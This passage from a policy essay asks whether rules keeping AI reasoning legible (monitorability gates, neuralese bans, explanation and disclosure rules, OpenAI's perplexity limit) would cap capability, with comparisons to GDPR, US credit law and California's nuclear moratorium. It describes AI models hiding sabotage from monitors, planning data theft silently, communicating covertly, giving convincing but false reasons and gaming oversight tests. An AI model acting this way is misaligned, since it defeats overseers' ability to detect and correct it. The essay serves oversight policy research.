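The same difficulty arises without a computer in the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. At an hour a page, a specialist would need seven and a half years of full-time work to read it. One person could do that in a lifetime, but mathematicians have mostly relied on specialists who each know a part.

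Axiom Math (2026) announced in October, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Readers can now be surer that the theorem is true, but they don't understand it any better. The five-page invariant subspace paper may well give a single reader far more insight.

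The two cases weaken the argument that people cannot follow reasoning past a certain length. Both theorems are still used, although no single person has read every line of either proof. The cases also suggest that mathematicians want to understand a long proof's plan, be able to examine any part of it, and have some reliable assurance about the rest. An overseer looking for a hidden purpose in an AI system's plan would still need more than that.

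### A conference that tests whether authors understand their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a kind of legibility requirement for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The organisers want speakers to be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

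The main test is a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

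The other rules support this one. All authors must be human and named, and each may appear on at most five submissions, all of which are public. Under the STOC call for papers, the committee may also reject a paper unread if its first ten to twelve pages don't make the main ideas clear. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

Under these rules, a model can find a proof by any means, including reasoning that nobody could read, if a human author then learns the proof well enough to explain it. They would exclude a correct, machine-checked solution to a famous problem if no human author could present it. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT would not qualify in its archived form because the company is its only listed author. Somebody would first have to do roughly what O'Donnell, Mazor and Pass did.

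A half-hour talk tests for the sort of understanding that Fortnow's adviser wanted and the young Fortnow lacked, but it can't show that the speaker has followed a hundred pages of argument. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow expects the video to show whether at least one author understands the paper and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries that it will count against non-native English speakers. Some authors may read out an AI-written script, though he thinks reviewers would easily notice.

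The rules didn't keep the number of submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In November the public STOC list showed 1,665 papers. The deadline for videos hadn't yet passed, so some authors may have dropped out since. Without the limit of five papers per author, there might have been even more.

With this growth, people may not be able to follow all the papers that AI helps to write as fast as they arrive, even if they can follow each one. STOC's committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews, each member has about fifty to do, before handing any to outside reviewers. A rule that required human understanding before anyone used a result would then create a queue. If AI systems kept speeding up and human readers didn't, the queue would keep growing, and the rule would limit the total flow of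 results without putting any particular result out of reach. AI help with reading shortens the queue, and Moshkovitz, Tao, Mazor and Pass all used it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In these mathematical cases, people had a written argument to start from, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, gives no reasons for its moves. It learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, investigated whether it had learned things about chess that people didn't know, and whether the best human players could learn them too.

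The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept those more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, since these were more likely to be new to people. They then tried to teach each remaining concept to a weaker version of the network by training it on example positions, and discarded any it failed to learn.

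Four leading grandmasters took part in the human study. Each first chose moves in positions that illustrated a few of the concepts. They then saw the lines that AlphaZero preferred in those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the new positions than on the first ones, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

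Those figures rest on very little data. Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, so a gain of 6 points means finding AlphaZero's move in one more position. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up or from learning that the right move would be an odd one. Even at the end, the four grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in about half of the positions.

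How the researchers chose the concepts matters more for the question of a ceiling, because they discarded any that a weaker network couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, drawn from those most likely to be teachable. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on such concepts. The grandmasters also learned to choose moves, which isn't the same as being able to explain why the moves are good. Still, this is some of the only direct evidence that people can get knowledge out of a system that can't explain itself, which Christiano feared they might be unable to do. The researchers' tools were fairly new, and better ones might extract more.

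### Explanations with nothing to test them against

Mathematics is a field where understanding a result after the fact is unusually easy. O'Donnell could look for a simple proof knowing that one proof existed, because the proof assistant Lean had already checked OpenAI's. If his explanation had contained a mistake, some step would have failed. This protection is incomplete, however. Gasarch notes that whoever translates a theorem into Lean may get it slightly wrong, so that the software verifies a different theorem. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Szeider did this for the refutation and found that the statement was correct, although for a slightly slower algorithm.

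Chess offers a weaker check. No one can prove that most of AlphaZero's moves are best, but anyone can play the game out, and the stronger player wins more often. AlphaZero's record of wins gave the grandmasters a reason to study its odd-looking moves.

A business strategy, a diplomatic message or a judgement that a bridge design is sound usually comes with neither kind of check. Suppose an AI system advises a government to raise interest rates slowly, and economists work out a clear explanation of why that is wise. They might have worked out an equally clear explanation for bad advice, and no step in it would have failed the way a wrong step in a proof does. Results may not arrive for years, and by then other events will have affected them too. The problem is worse with persuasion, because a system that is good at it can also make people feel they have understood.

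People might be just as able to follow superhuman reasoning in these fields as in mathematics, but this would be much harder to test. A study like Schut and colleagues' could teach executives the patterns behind an AI system's business decisions. To tell whether they had learned anything of value, the researchers would need to score the executives' later decisions by something other than agreement with the system.

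## How the wording of the rule decides whether it caps capability

People have proposed several kinds of rule to ensure that humans can still follow AI reasoning, and a model can pass one and fail another. One kind bans architectures that do extensive latent reasoning. Another lets a company use a model only while its overseers can still detect serious misbehaviour. A third requires an explanation for each decision. A fourth requires only disclosure, so developers may build what they like as long as they report how well people can monitor it.

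Three hypothetical models illustrate how much the choice of wording matters. The plain writer reasons in readable text, and monitors catch it when it misbehaves. The latent reasoner writes almost nothing, but its developer's interpretability tools can detect misbehavior from its internal activations. The silent planner has an ordinary architecture and usually writes out its reasoning, but it could plan to steal data without writing any of the plan down.

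| Model | Architecture ban | Performance gate | Explanation for each decision | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain writer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed once reported |
| Latent reasoner | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if it can give reasons afterwards | Allowed once reported |
| Silent planner | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if its reasons look sound | Allowed once reported |

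The ban and the gate produce opposite results for the latent reasoner and the silent planner. AI safety researchers argued about these two kinds of rule in a 2026 online exchange, which began when Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, asked how best to ban neuralese.

### Hubinger's gate

Hubinger started from the reports in which AI companies argue that their models are safe enough to use. He thinks the most important argument in them is that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, largely because they still have to think it through in writing. On this view, neuralese is bad mainly because it would help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of neuralese reply that interpretability tools will make up for the lost text. Hubinger argued that if these defenders are right, they should be able to demonstrate it.

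Hubinger suggested that companies agree to use a model internally only if it can't complete serious sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after somebody has tried hard to bring out that ability. The monitor could draw on any interpretability technique the company uses in practice. He proposed that the companies might start with a joint statement, perhaps asking governments to legislate, rather than a full ban. He expected the models of the time to pass, so the rule would not yet have excluded any of them.

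Hubinger conceded that this is in some sense a capability-based gate, but he argued that a developer could always get past it. The developer could improve its monitoring and interpretability until the monitor was again stronger than the model. If neuralese or training against the chain of thought had caused the problem, it could instead go back to readable reasoning. If chains of thought stopped being informative, the gate would also block further progress through written reasoning and push developers towards interpretability.

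One respondent liked the proposed gate but called it somewhat of a capability cap. Scaling models up is a main source of new capability, and it also makes them better at silent reasoning, so the gate would halt scaling unless monitoring kept pace. The respondent saw this as an advantage. To them, "neuralese" seemed too vague a term for a binding rule, whereas the gate would limit the specific kind of progress that makes models harder to monitor.

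Whether Hubinger's "always" holds depends on why a model fails. Suppose a company requires its monitor to catch 95% of sabotage attempts, and the rate falls from 98% with the old model to 90% with the new one. If the rate fell because the company penalised incriminating text during training, it could retrain without the penalty and lose little capability. But if it fell because the new model is a better predictor, going back means using a weaker model until monitoring improves, with no guarantee of when that will happen.

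The gate therefore caps capability at the point where models become better at hiding things than overseers are at finding them. That point moves as overseers improve, and developers might never reach it. Hubinger has in mind a monitor about as capable as the model it watches, so each new generation of models would also bring a more capable monitor.

Another participant questioned the starting point, because models had recently caused serious incidents that monitoring missed. Some of those failures had more to do with the companies than with the monitors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion if it had been running. A gate that tests what a monitor can detect is of little use unless the company is also required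 to run the monitor.

### The case for ruling on the architecture

The respondent who preferred an architecture rule found Hubinger's gate reasonable, and tentatively better than no commitment on monitorability, but worried mainly about how companies behave once a model exists. By then a team has put enormous effort into the model and has strong incentives to ship it. For every new model, staff would have to argue over whether the tests were fair and whether an improved monitor was good enough, and the respondent expected the decision to lean towards deployment each time. Redoing a training run is extremely expensive, so a company might instead do a little extra training to "fix" the model's monitorability, and then argue about whether that had worked.

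Someone defending the gate replied that clear evidence of harm makes it easier to get a technique removed from the next training run. The respondent agreed that evidence would help but doubted it would arrive in time, because a new architecture might change how fast silent reasoning improves without changing where it starts.

As an invented example, suppose an ordinary design and a latent one can both handle ten-minute tasks without writing out any reasoning. That limit doubles with each generation of the ordinary design and triples with each generation of the latent one. After one generation, the limits are 20 and 30 minutes, a difference that a hopeful team could attribute to chance. After three, they are 80 and 270 minutes, and by then the company may have built everything around the latent design.

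The respondent also argued that tests cover only the misbehaviour that overseers have already thought of. Someone who reads a chain of thought may notice a problem that nobody was looking for. A model could pass every test in the gate even after its overseers had lost most of the information that lets them notice such problems.

An architecture rule may be easier to draft than the complaint about vagueness suggests. Another participant pointed out that "neuralese" covers both text that has drifted until people can't interpret it and architectures that allow unlimited computation between one readable token and the next. This participant thought such architectures were less likely to become a problem (perhaps 25%) but potentially much more dangerous, and noted that they have a precise mathematical definition. Opaque serial depth provides such a definition. With a limit of 17,000, the 64-layer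 model used earlier to illustrate the measure could run its layers three times (a depth of 16,512) but not four (22,016), and its developer could check this before training.

A ban on latent reasoning architectures would exclude very little today. Davies and Bearman note that nobody has confirmed that any frontier model uses one, and whether Astra complied would depend on how the rule defined them. The ban also wouldn't cover ordinary models that get better at silent reasoning, so the silent planner would stay legal however capable it became.

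If latent designs become more capable than the permitted ones, though, this wording is the most likely of the four to become a de facto cap. A developer can always comply by choosing another architecture, but the value of *k* it has to accept would rise as the forbidden designs improved. Better interpretability wouldn't help, because the rule forbids the architecture whether or not anybody can read its internal numbers, so the cap would last until somebody changed the rule. Microsoft's clause against neuralese has the same drawback.

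### An explanation for each decision

Under the third wording, a system can have any architecture but must give reasons for its decisions. If any readable explanation is enough, the rule excludes almost no language models, because the leading ones will explain any decision they are asked about. It would exclude a system like AlphaZero, which gives no reasons for its moves, and any system that acted on something like an experienced programmer's hunch, unless their developers attached a second model to write the explanations. As models improve, they should also get better at explaining, so the main limit would be how much people have time to read.

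The explanation may be false, however, because a model may have learned to give reasons that people find convincing, as Christiano feared. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode but explains that she has only £500 in savings. The figure is correct, and a loan officer would find the reason sensible. The lender could expose the mistake by changing the savings to £20,000 and running the model again. If the model still refuses, low savings alone weren't the reason. This test is much harder to apply to a two-hundred-page business plan than to a short form, because changing one fact in the plan could reasonably change much of the rest.

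A stricter rule could require the model's actual reasons for each decision. Developers can't yet show that a chain of thought contains everything that influenced an answer, so read literally, this rule might exclude every leading model. That makes it close to a prohibition, although it differs by only a few words from the looser version, which is close to a formality. Developers could comply only by making large advances in interpretability or by building a different kind of system, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

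### Disclosure, and what it would take to go further

A disclosure rule excludes no model, now or later, provided that developers report honestly. The industry has moved some way towards accepting disclosure as a voluntary norm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers run standard monitorability tests once these exist and report the results in model cards "as appropriate".

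Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the news about Astra's looping, asks for much more. Companies would regularly report, with outside verification, how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or hidden communication between agents. They would share their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see unredacted results and run their own experiments. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, including which architectures they regard as risky and what evidence would persuade them that such a design could be monitored safely.

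The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Covering prototypes partly answers the worry about finished models without banning anything, because a company loses less by abandoning a design early in research. Outsiders might not have to see the architecture. Redwood suggests it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the verifier.

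The respondent who wanted an architecture rule was also interested in transparency. A company has less reason to game a test that can't block its model, so it could report on a wider range of tests, including some too delicate to be used to block a model.

Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose that developers report five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture, how readable the text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's computation, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much monitoring improves when it covers the text as well as the model's actions. Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none reports all five, although each item has been reported by at least one company.

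They hope that disclosure will make companies embarrassed to let monitorability decline, and will assure each company that its rivals are also making sacrifices to preserve it. Astra casts doubt on the first hope. OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability, drew a lot of criticism, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that how much more is needed depends on the "monitorability tax", the burden on developers of keeping models monitorable, relative to the benefit to society. If the tax is low, companies might keep a voluntary agreement. If it is higher, a government could require readable reasoning by law or refuse to buy models without it. If developers might then move abroad or lose to foreign rivals, governments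 may need an international agreement.

Nobody knows how much efficiency AI would lose if its reasoning had to be readable. In an informal poll the three ran of people who work on technical AI safety, the median guess was that latent reasoning would be about ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI matches people in every area, but the answers varied hugely. A company acting alone would be unlikely to accept a tenfold loss of efficiency on the strength of a promise, since in the earlier example it meant a wait of more than three years.

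For this reason, Delaney and colleagues also recommend steps that make sense whatever the cost. They want developers to publish monitorability evaluations, governments to prepare ways to verify compliance with a later rule, and outside researchers to work on monitoring new architectures in case the effort to preserve current ones fails.

### A limit stated openly

All these wordings concern how well people can see what a model is doing, but OpenAI has proposed limiting capability itself. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits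 on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

The suggested measure is perplexity. Suppose a model predicting a two-token text gives the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token a probability of 1/8, for a combined probability of 1/16. A model choosing evenly among four options each time would also reach 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is about 1.39.

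*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Small differences in log-perplexity evidently go with large differences in what models can do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

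The perplexity score depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If one model gives "sunflower" a probability of 1/16 as a single token, its perplexity on the word is 16. If another splits it into "sun" and "flower" and gives each a probability of 1/4, the whole word has the same probability, but the perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for. One way would be to average over characters instead of tokens.

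An open limit of this kind is closer to a legibility requirement than it first appears. Pachocki's version would hold only until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Both this limit and Hubinger's gate would lift when monitoring improved. But a developer whose model was past the perplexity limit would have to wait for the agreed milestone even if its own monitor caught everything, whereas the gate would let it proceed.

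Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) summarises these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*.

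Loss measures pretraining, not what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Developers could also cheat easily by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as capable. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and a tenth of the test text is of a kind that no customer cares about. If the developer leaves that kind of text out of training and the log-perplexity on it rises to 1.30, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.76. By this measure, the model has gone back to the level of the one that produced the mathematics results.

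Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Kaplan said in the same reply that companies could also use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models. He would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss.

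The objection about reinforcement learning is serious if the aim is to cap capability, but less so if the aim is to keep reasoning in a form humans can follow. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning silently. A limit on how low perplexity can go would therefore restrain one source of silent reasoning and still let developers gain capability by having models write for longer. But it would do little to stop text from becoming garbled during reinforcement learning, and might make the garbling worse.

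People who want to slow AI down disagree about what to measure instead. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computation. Under a limit on finished models, he argues, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and the pause could end abruptly if somebody used or stole them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure to track. He quotes a comment from Tenobrus, of the evaluation organisation METR, that perplexity is a much better guide than computation alone because efficiency gains drive so much of the acceleration. For example, if better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, a fixed limit on computation would after three years allow models that would have needed eight times as much at the start.

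### Gaming the rule and tracking the danger

An architecture rule based on depth is probably the hardest to game, because anyone with access to the design can recalculate the depth. But Redwood warns that agents could share parts of the internal numbers they store while reading, and so communicate in a way people can't read, with only a small increase in depth. Depth is also only loosely related to danger, which is a bigger weakness. A deep model may be harmless, while the silent planner complies with the rule.

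Hubinger's gate comes closest to measuring the danger, at least for the kinds of sabotage people have thought to test. It also gives a company the most room to argue, because the result depends on how hard someone tried to make the model misbehave. Perplexity measures the danger less directly than the gate does and, if Kaplan is right, is easier to manipulate than depth. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that anyone who wanted to could easily sabotage the score on a known set of texts.

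Explanations are even easier to game if the rule asks only for reasons that satisfy a reader, and they reveal danger only when they are true. Under a disclosure rule, developers are tempted to choose flattering tests or report results selectively, so Redwood, like Davies and Bearman, wants outsiders to check the results.

The respondent who preferred an architecture rule asked whether companies could adopt both that rule and Hubinger's gate. Each would cover a weakness in the other, and with the architecture rule in place, somewhat less would depend on the arguments over finished models. But the combination would forbid both the silent planner and the latent reasoner, even a latent reasoner that overseers could monitor well. It would probably give the most protection of the rules compared here, but it would cap capability more tightly than either rule alone.

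## When earlier conditions on technology acted as bans

To call a legibility requirement a de facto cap is partly to predict what will happen once the rule is in force. Older laws give some idea of how such predictions turn out. Europe and the United States already require companies to explain certain decisions about people, and companies there still use complex models. California barred new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, and fifty years later that condition still blocks them.

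### Deep learning under EU data protection law

In January 2018, four months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos tweeted that its demand for explanations was "making deep learning illegal". Deep learning trains large neural networks, whose workings even their builders often can't explain. In a reply collected by Synced (2018), the cardiologist Eric Topol said that human intelligence is unexplainable too, so the same argument would outlaw it. KDnuggets' *Will GDPR Make Machine Learning Illegal?* (2018) pointed out that explaining how an algorithm works in general is a different task from explaining a single decision, and may be much harder.

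Domingos would be right only if the law covered neural networks in general and required an account of their inner workings. Its main article on automated decisions covers only those that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing an online loan application. Translating a novel, for example, involves no such decision. Companies may still automate these decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Another article entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and for some years lawyers disagreed about whether that meant an explanation of the individual decision.

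The question reached the EU's highest court after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

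In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". The company had to tell her, in terms she could understand, what procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, however complex the calculation. The court also held that neither a formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

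A neural network can pass that test, because the company can change an entry and run the model again, as with the loan applicant's savings. If the model would have accepted CK with fewer recent addresses, she can dispute the addresses in her file, even if nobody knows how the network combines them with everything else.

The prediction failed because the law covers fewer systems than Domingos assumed and requires a much simpler kind of explanation, which a company can produce by itself. Some companies may still have chosen weaker models to avoid legal trouble. The court also addressed the objection that explanations reveal trade secrets. A company can show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. A legibility rule could use the same arrangement for AI developers who don't want to publish their architectures.

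The comparison with frontier AI is weakest on timing. CK received her explanation after the refusal, which was soon enough because she could still contest the decision. Someone overseeing an AI agent needs to understand a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out, and may not know which facts to vary.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant, partly to discourage discrimination and partly so that applicants can correct mistakes or improve their credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that someone failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the main factors it actually used, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't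 have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the law requires much less than reasoning a person can follow.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that they can't use not understanding their own models as a defence. Read literally, this is a conditional ban on some black-box models.

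Lenders don't seem to have treated the requirement to give reasons for adverse credit decisions as a ban on complex models. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) described black-box models as "widely used among creditors" at the time. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) quotes the bureau as saying that law-abiding companies had long used advanced methods and still gave reasons. In its circular, the bureau also acknowledged that some lenders may apply explanation methods to a finished model. This evidence is thin because neither law firm counted lenders, and nobody knows how many lenders kept to simpler models because of the rule.

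The circular warned that such methods only approximate a model, and that lenders have to check how accurate the approximation is. Suppose, for example, that a model rejects anyone who has high debts or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. If the lender tests each fact by changing it alone, the model still rejects the applicant because of the other one, so the test wrongly suggests that neither fact mattered. Changing facts two at a time would show that both did, but a file with 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

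The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. The circular only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. Without the bureau's formal statement that a complicated model is no excuse, it may be less clear how strictly regulators will apply this duty to machine learning.

Lenders also have a fallback that frontier developers lack. A lender that can't explain its neural network can go back to a simple scoring rule and, judging by the experiments on tabular data, probably lose little accuracy, but nobody has a simple, readable substitute for a model that writes software.

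### How California's condition became a moratorium

In 1976, California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. The legislature could overturn that finding. A second condition concerned reprocessing used fuel. *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019) exempts reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

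A utility that wanted to build a plant could do nothing to meet the condition on disposal, because only the federal government could approve a method. The condition could still have looked modest because, as a federal appeals court later put it, California was concerned with whether a method existed and left its adequacy to the federal government. The federal government was supposed to start accepting used fuel by 1998, and Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), technical problems, lawsuits, poor management and rising costs then delayed the programme, and the Energy Commission has never made the finding that the condition requires.

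The law stopped actual plans for nuclear plants, at least at first. Pacific Gas & Electric had hoped to build ten along the coast, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). When it and another utility sued, the trial court found that the law had made further investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the companies would revive their plans if they won.

The law's effect since then is harder to judge. Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer named on the 1983 brief defending the law, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no California power company had shown any interest in building more nuclear plants, given their cost and inflexibility. If he is right, repealing the moratorium years ago might have changed little.

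In 2012, campaigners proposed a ballot measure that would have applied the same conditions to plants already in operation. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *The Nuclear Waste Act of 2012* (2012), wrote that it "immediately prohibits" nuclear generation. The conditions were unmet and were expected to stay unmet for years, so requiring plants to meet them before generating power amounted to a ban.

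The moratorium is still in force. The Sierra Club counts about half a dozen failed attempts to get around it in twenty years. The latest bill, AB 2647, would originally have ended it, but lawmakers reduced the bill to a study, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on 30 September 2026. The Energy Commission has until 1 January 2028 to assess what new nuclear plants could contribute, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026).

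Lisa Calderon, who wrote the bill, complained that state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 projections because of the moratorium. The ban had therefore made it harder to find out what the state was giving up. A rule against building latent reasoners could have the same effect, since researchers can't measure *k* without a good latent design to compare with a legible one. Exempting small research models would help, though the results might not hold for frontier models.

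### The motive the Supreme Court declined to look for

The utilities' case reached the US Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Federal law reserved nuclear safety to the federal government but let states decide whether a plant made economic sense, so California could stop construction on economic grounds but not on safety grounds. The state argued that reactors' costs were impossible to predict because reactors might have to shut down if used fuel had nowhere to go and filled their storage pools.

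The utilities replied that this economic argument was a cover for worries about safety. They pointed out that the law set no conditions on the cost of a disposal method, and that another state commission already judged whether plants were economic. The law had also grown out of Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that cited harm to California's land and people and that voters had rejected.

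None of this persuaded the court. It reasoned that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal before the government had chosen a method, and that a legislature may decide for all plants a question that a commission would otherwise decide one plant at a time. Proposition 15 had failed and wasn't part of the case.

The court then gave two reasons for not searching for California's "true motive". Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, so there may be no single motive to find, and the state could have stopped the plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. The court accepted the "avowed economic purpose" and left it to Congress to decide whether states were misusing their powers. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to refuse nuclear plants because they are dangerous. The legal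 scholar Dan Tarlock (1983) also approved of the outcome but criticised the court for giving little useful guidance on when federal law overrides state law.

Some of the moratorium's supporters now describe it in terms of safety. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* quotes the committee's director, Haakon Williams, as saying that the moratorium "has always been contingent on finding a safe disposal method". That statement might have helped the utilities, but what an advocate says fifty years later is poor evidence of what legislators were thinking in 1976.

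In terms of the three meanings of "disguised", both sides accepted that the law had the effect of a ban, and the court refused to rule on whether anyone was hiding an intention. Motive was at issue only because federal law allowed one motive and forbade the other. With legibility requirements, the suspicion is reversed, since supporters talk openly about safety and critics suspect them of wanting a slowdown. A court would have reason to investigate that suspicion only if some higher law made slowing AI an unlawful aim. Otherwise, critics would do better to show what harm the rule does than to argue about its supporters' hidden motives.

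### Who could meet the condition

| | EU data protection law | US credit law | California nuclear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The company making the decision | The lender | The federal government, then the state |
| Could they comply at the start? | Yes | Yes, with most models | No |
| What is enough | A clear account of how the company used the person's data | The main reasons, stated accurately | An approved and demonstrated disposal method |
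| Does the rule expire? | No | No | No |

The biggest difference is who could meet the condition. A lender that wants to use a new model can work out how to explain it, and benefits directly if it succeeds. In California, the utilities wanted the nuclear plants, but the federal government had to solve the waste problem, and it could fail for decades without losing anything it wanted from California.

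How strictly officials read "explanation" also mattered a great deal in the two laws that use the idea. If the EU court had required an explanation that let CK follow every step inside a neural network, Domingos might have been right about automated credit decisions, but still not about deep learning in general.

None of the laws has an expiry date, so that can't explain why the outcomes differed, but an expiry date would have made a difference in California. People who wanted new plants had to get a new law through the legislature, while defenders of the moratorium only had to block it. If the moratorium had lapsed after ten years, its defenders would have had to win a vote to renew it. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that the state's lawmakers now worry much less about used fuel than about meeting their clean energy goals. The condition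 they inherited still concerns used fuel.

A legibility requirement for frontier AI could resemble either the credit rules or the nuclear one. Under Hubinger's gate, a developer can improve its own monitor and try again. A rule that forbade latent reasoning until a government institute declared interpretability tools good enough would be much closer to California's nuclear rule, especially if it set no deadline for the decision. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity, which would also wait for an agreed milestone, has some of the same weakness. Whoever drafts such a rule could let developers submit evidence, name a body to judge it, and require an answer within, say, six months.

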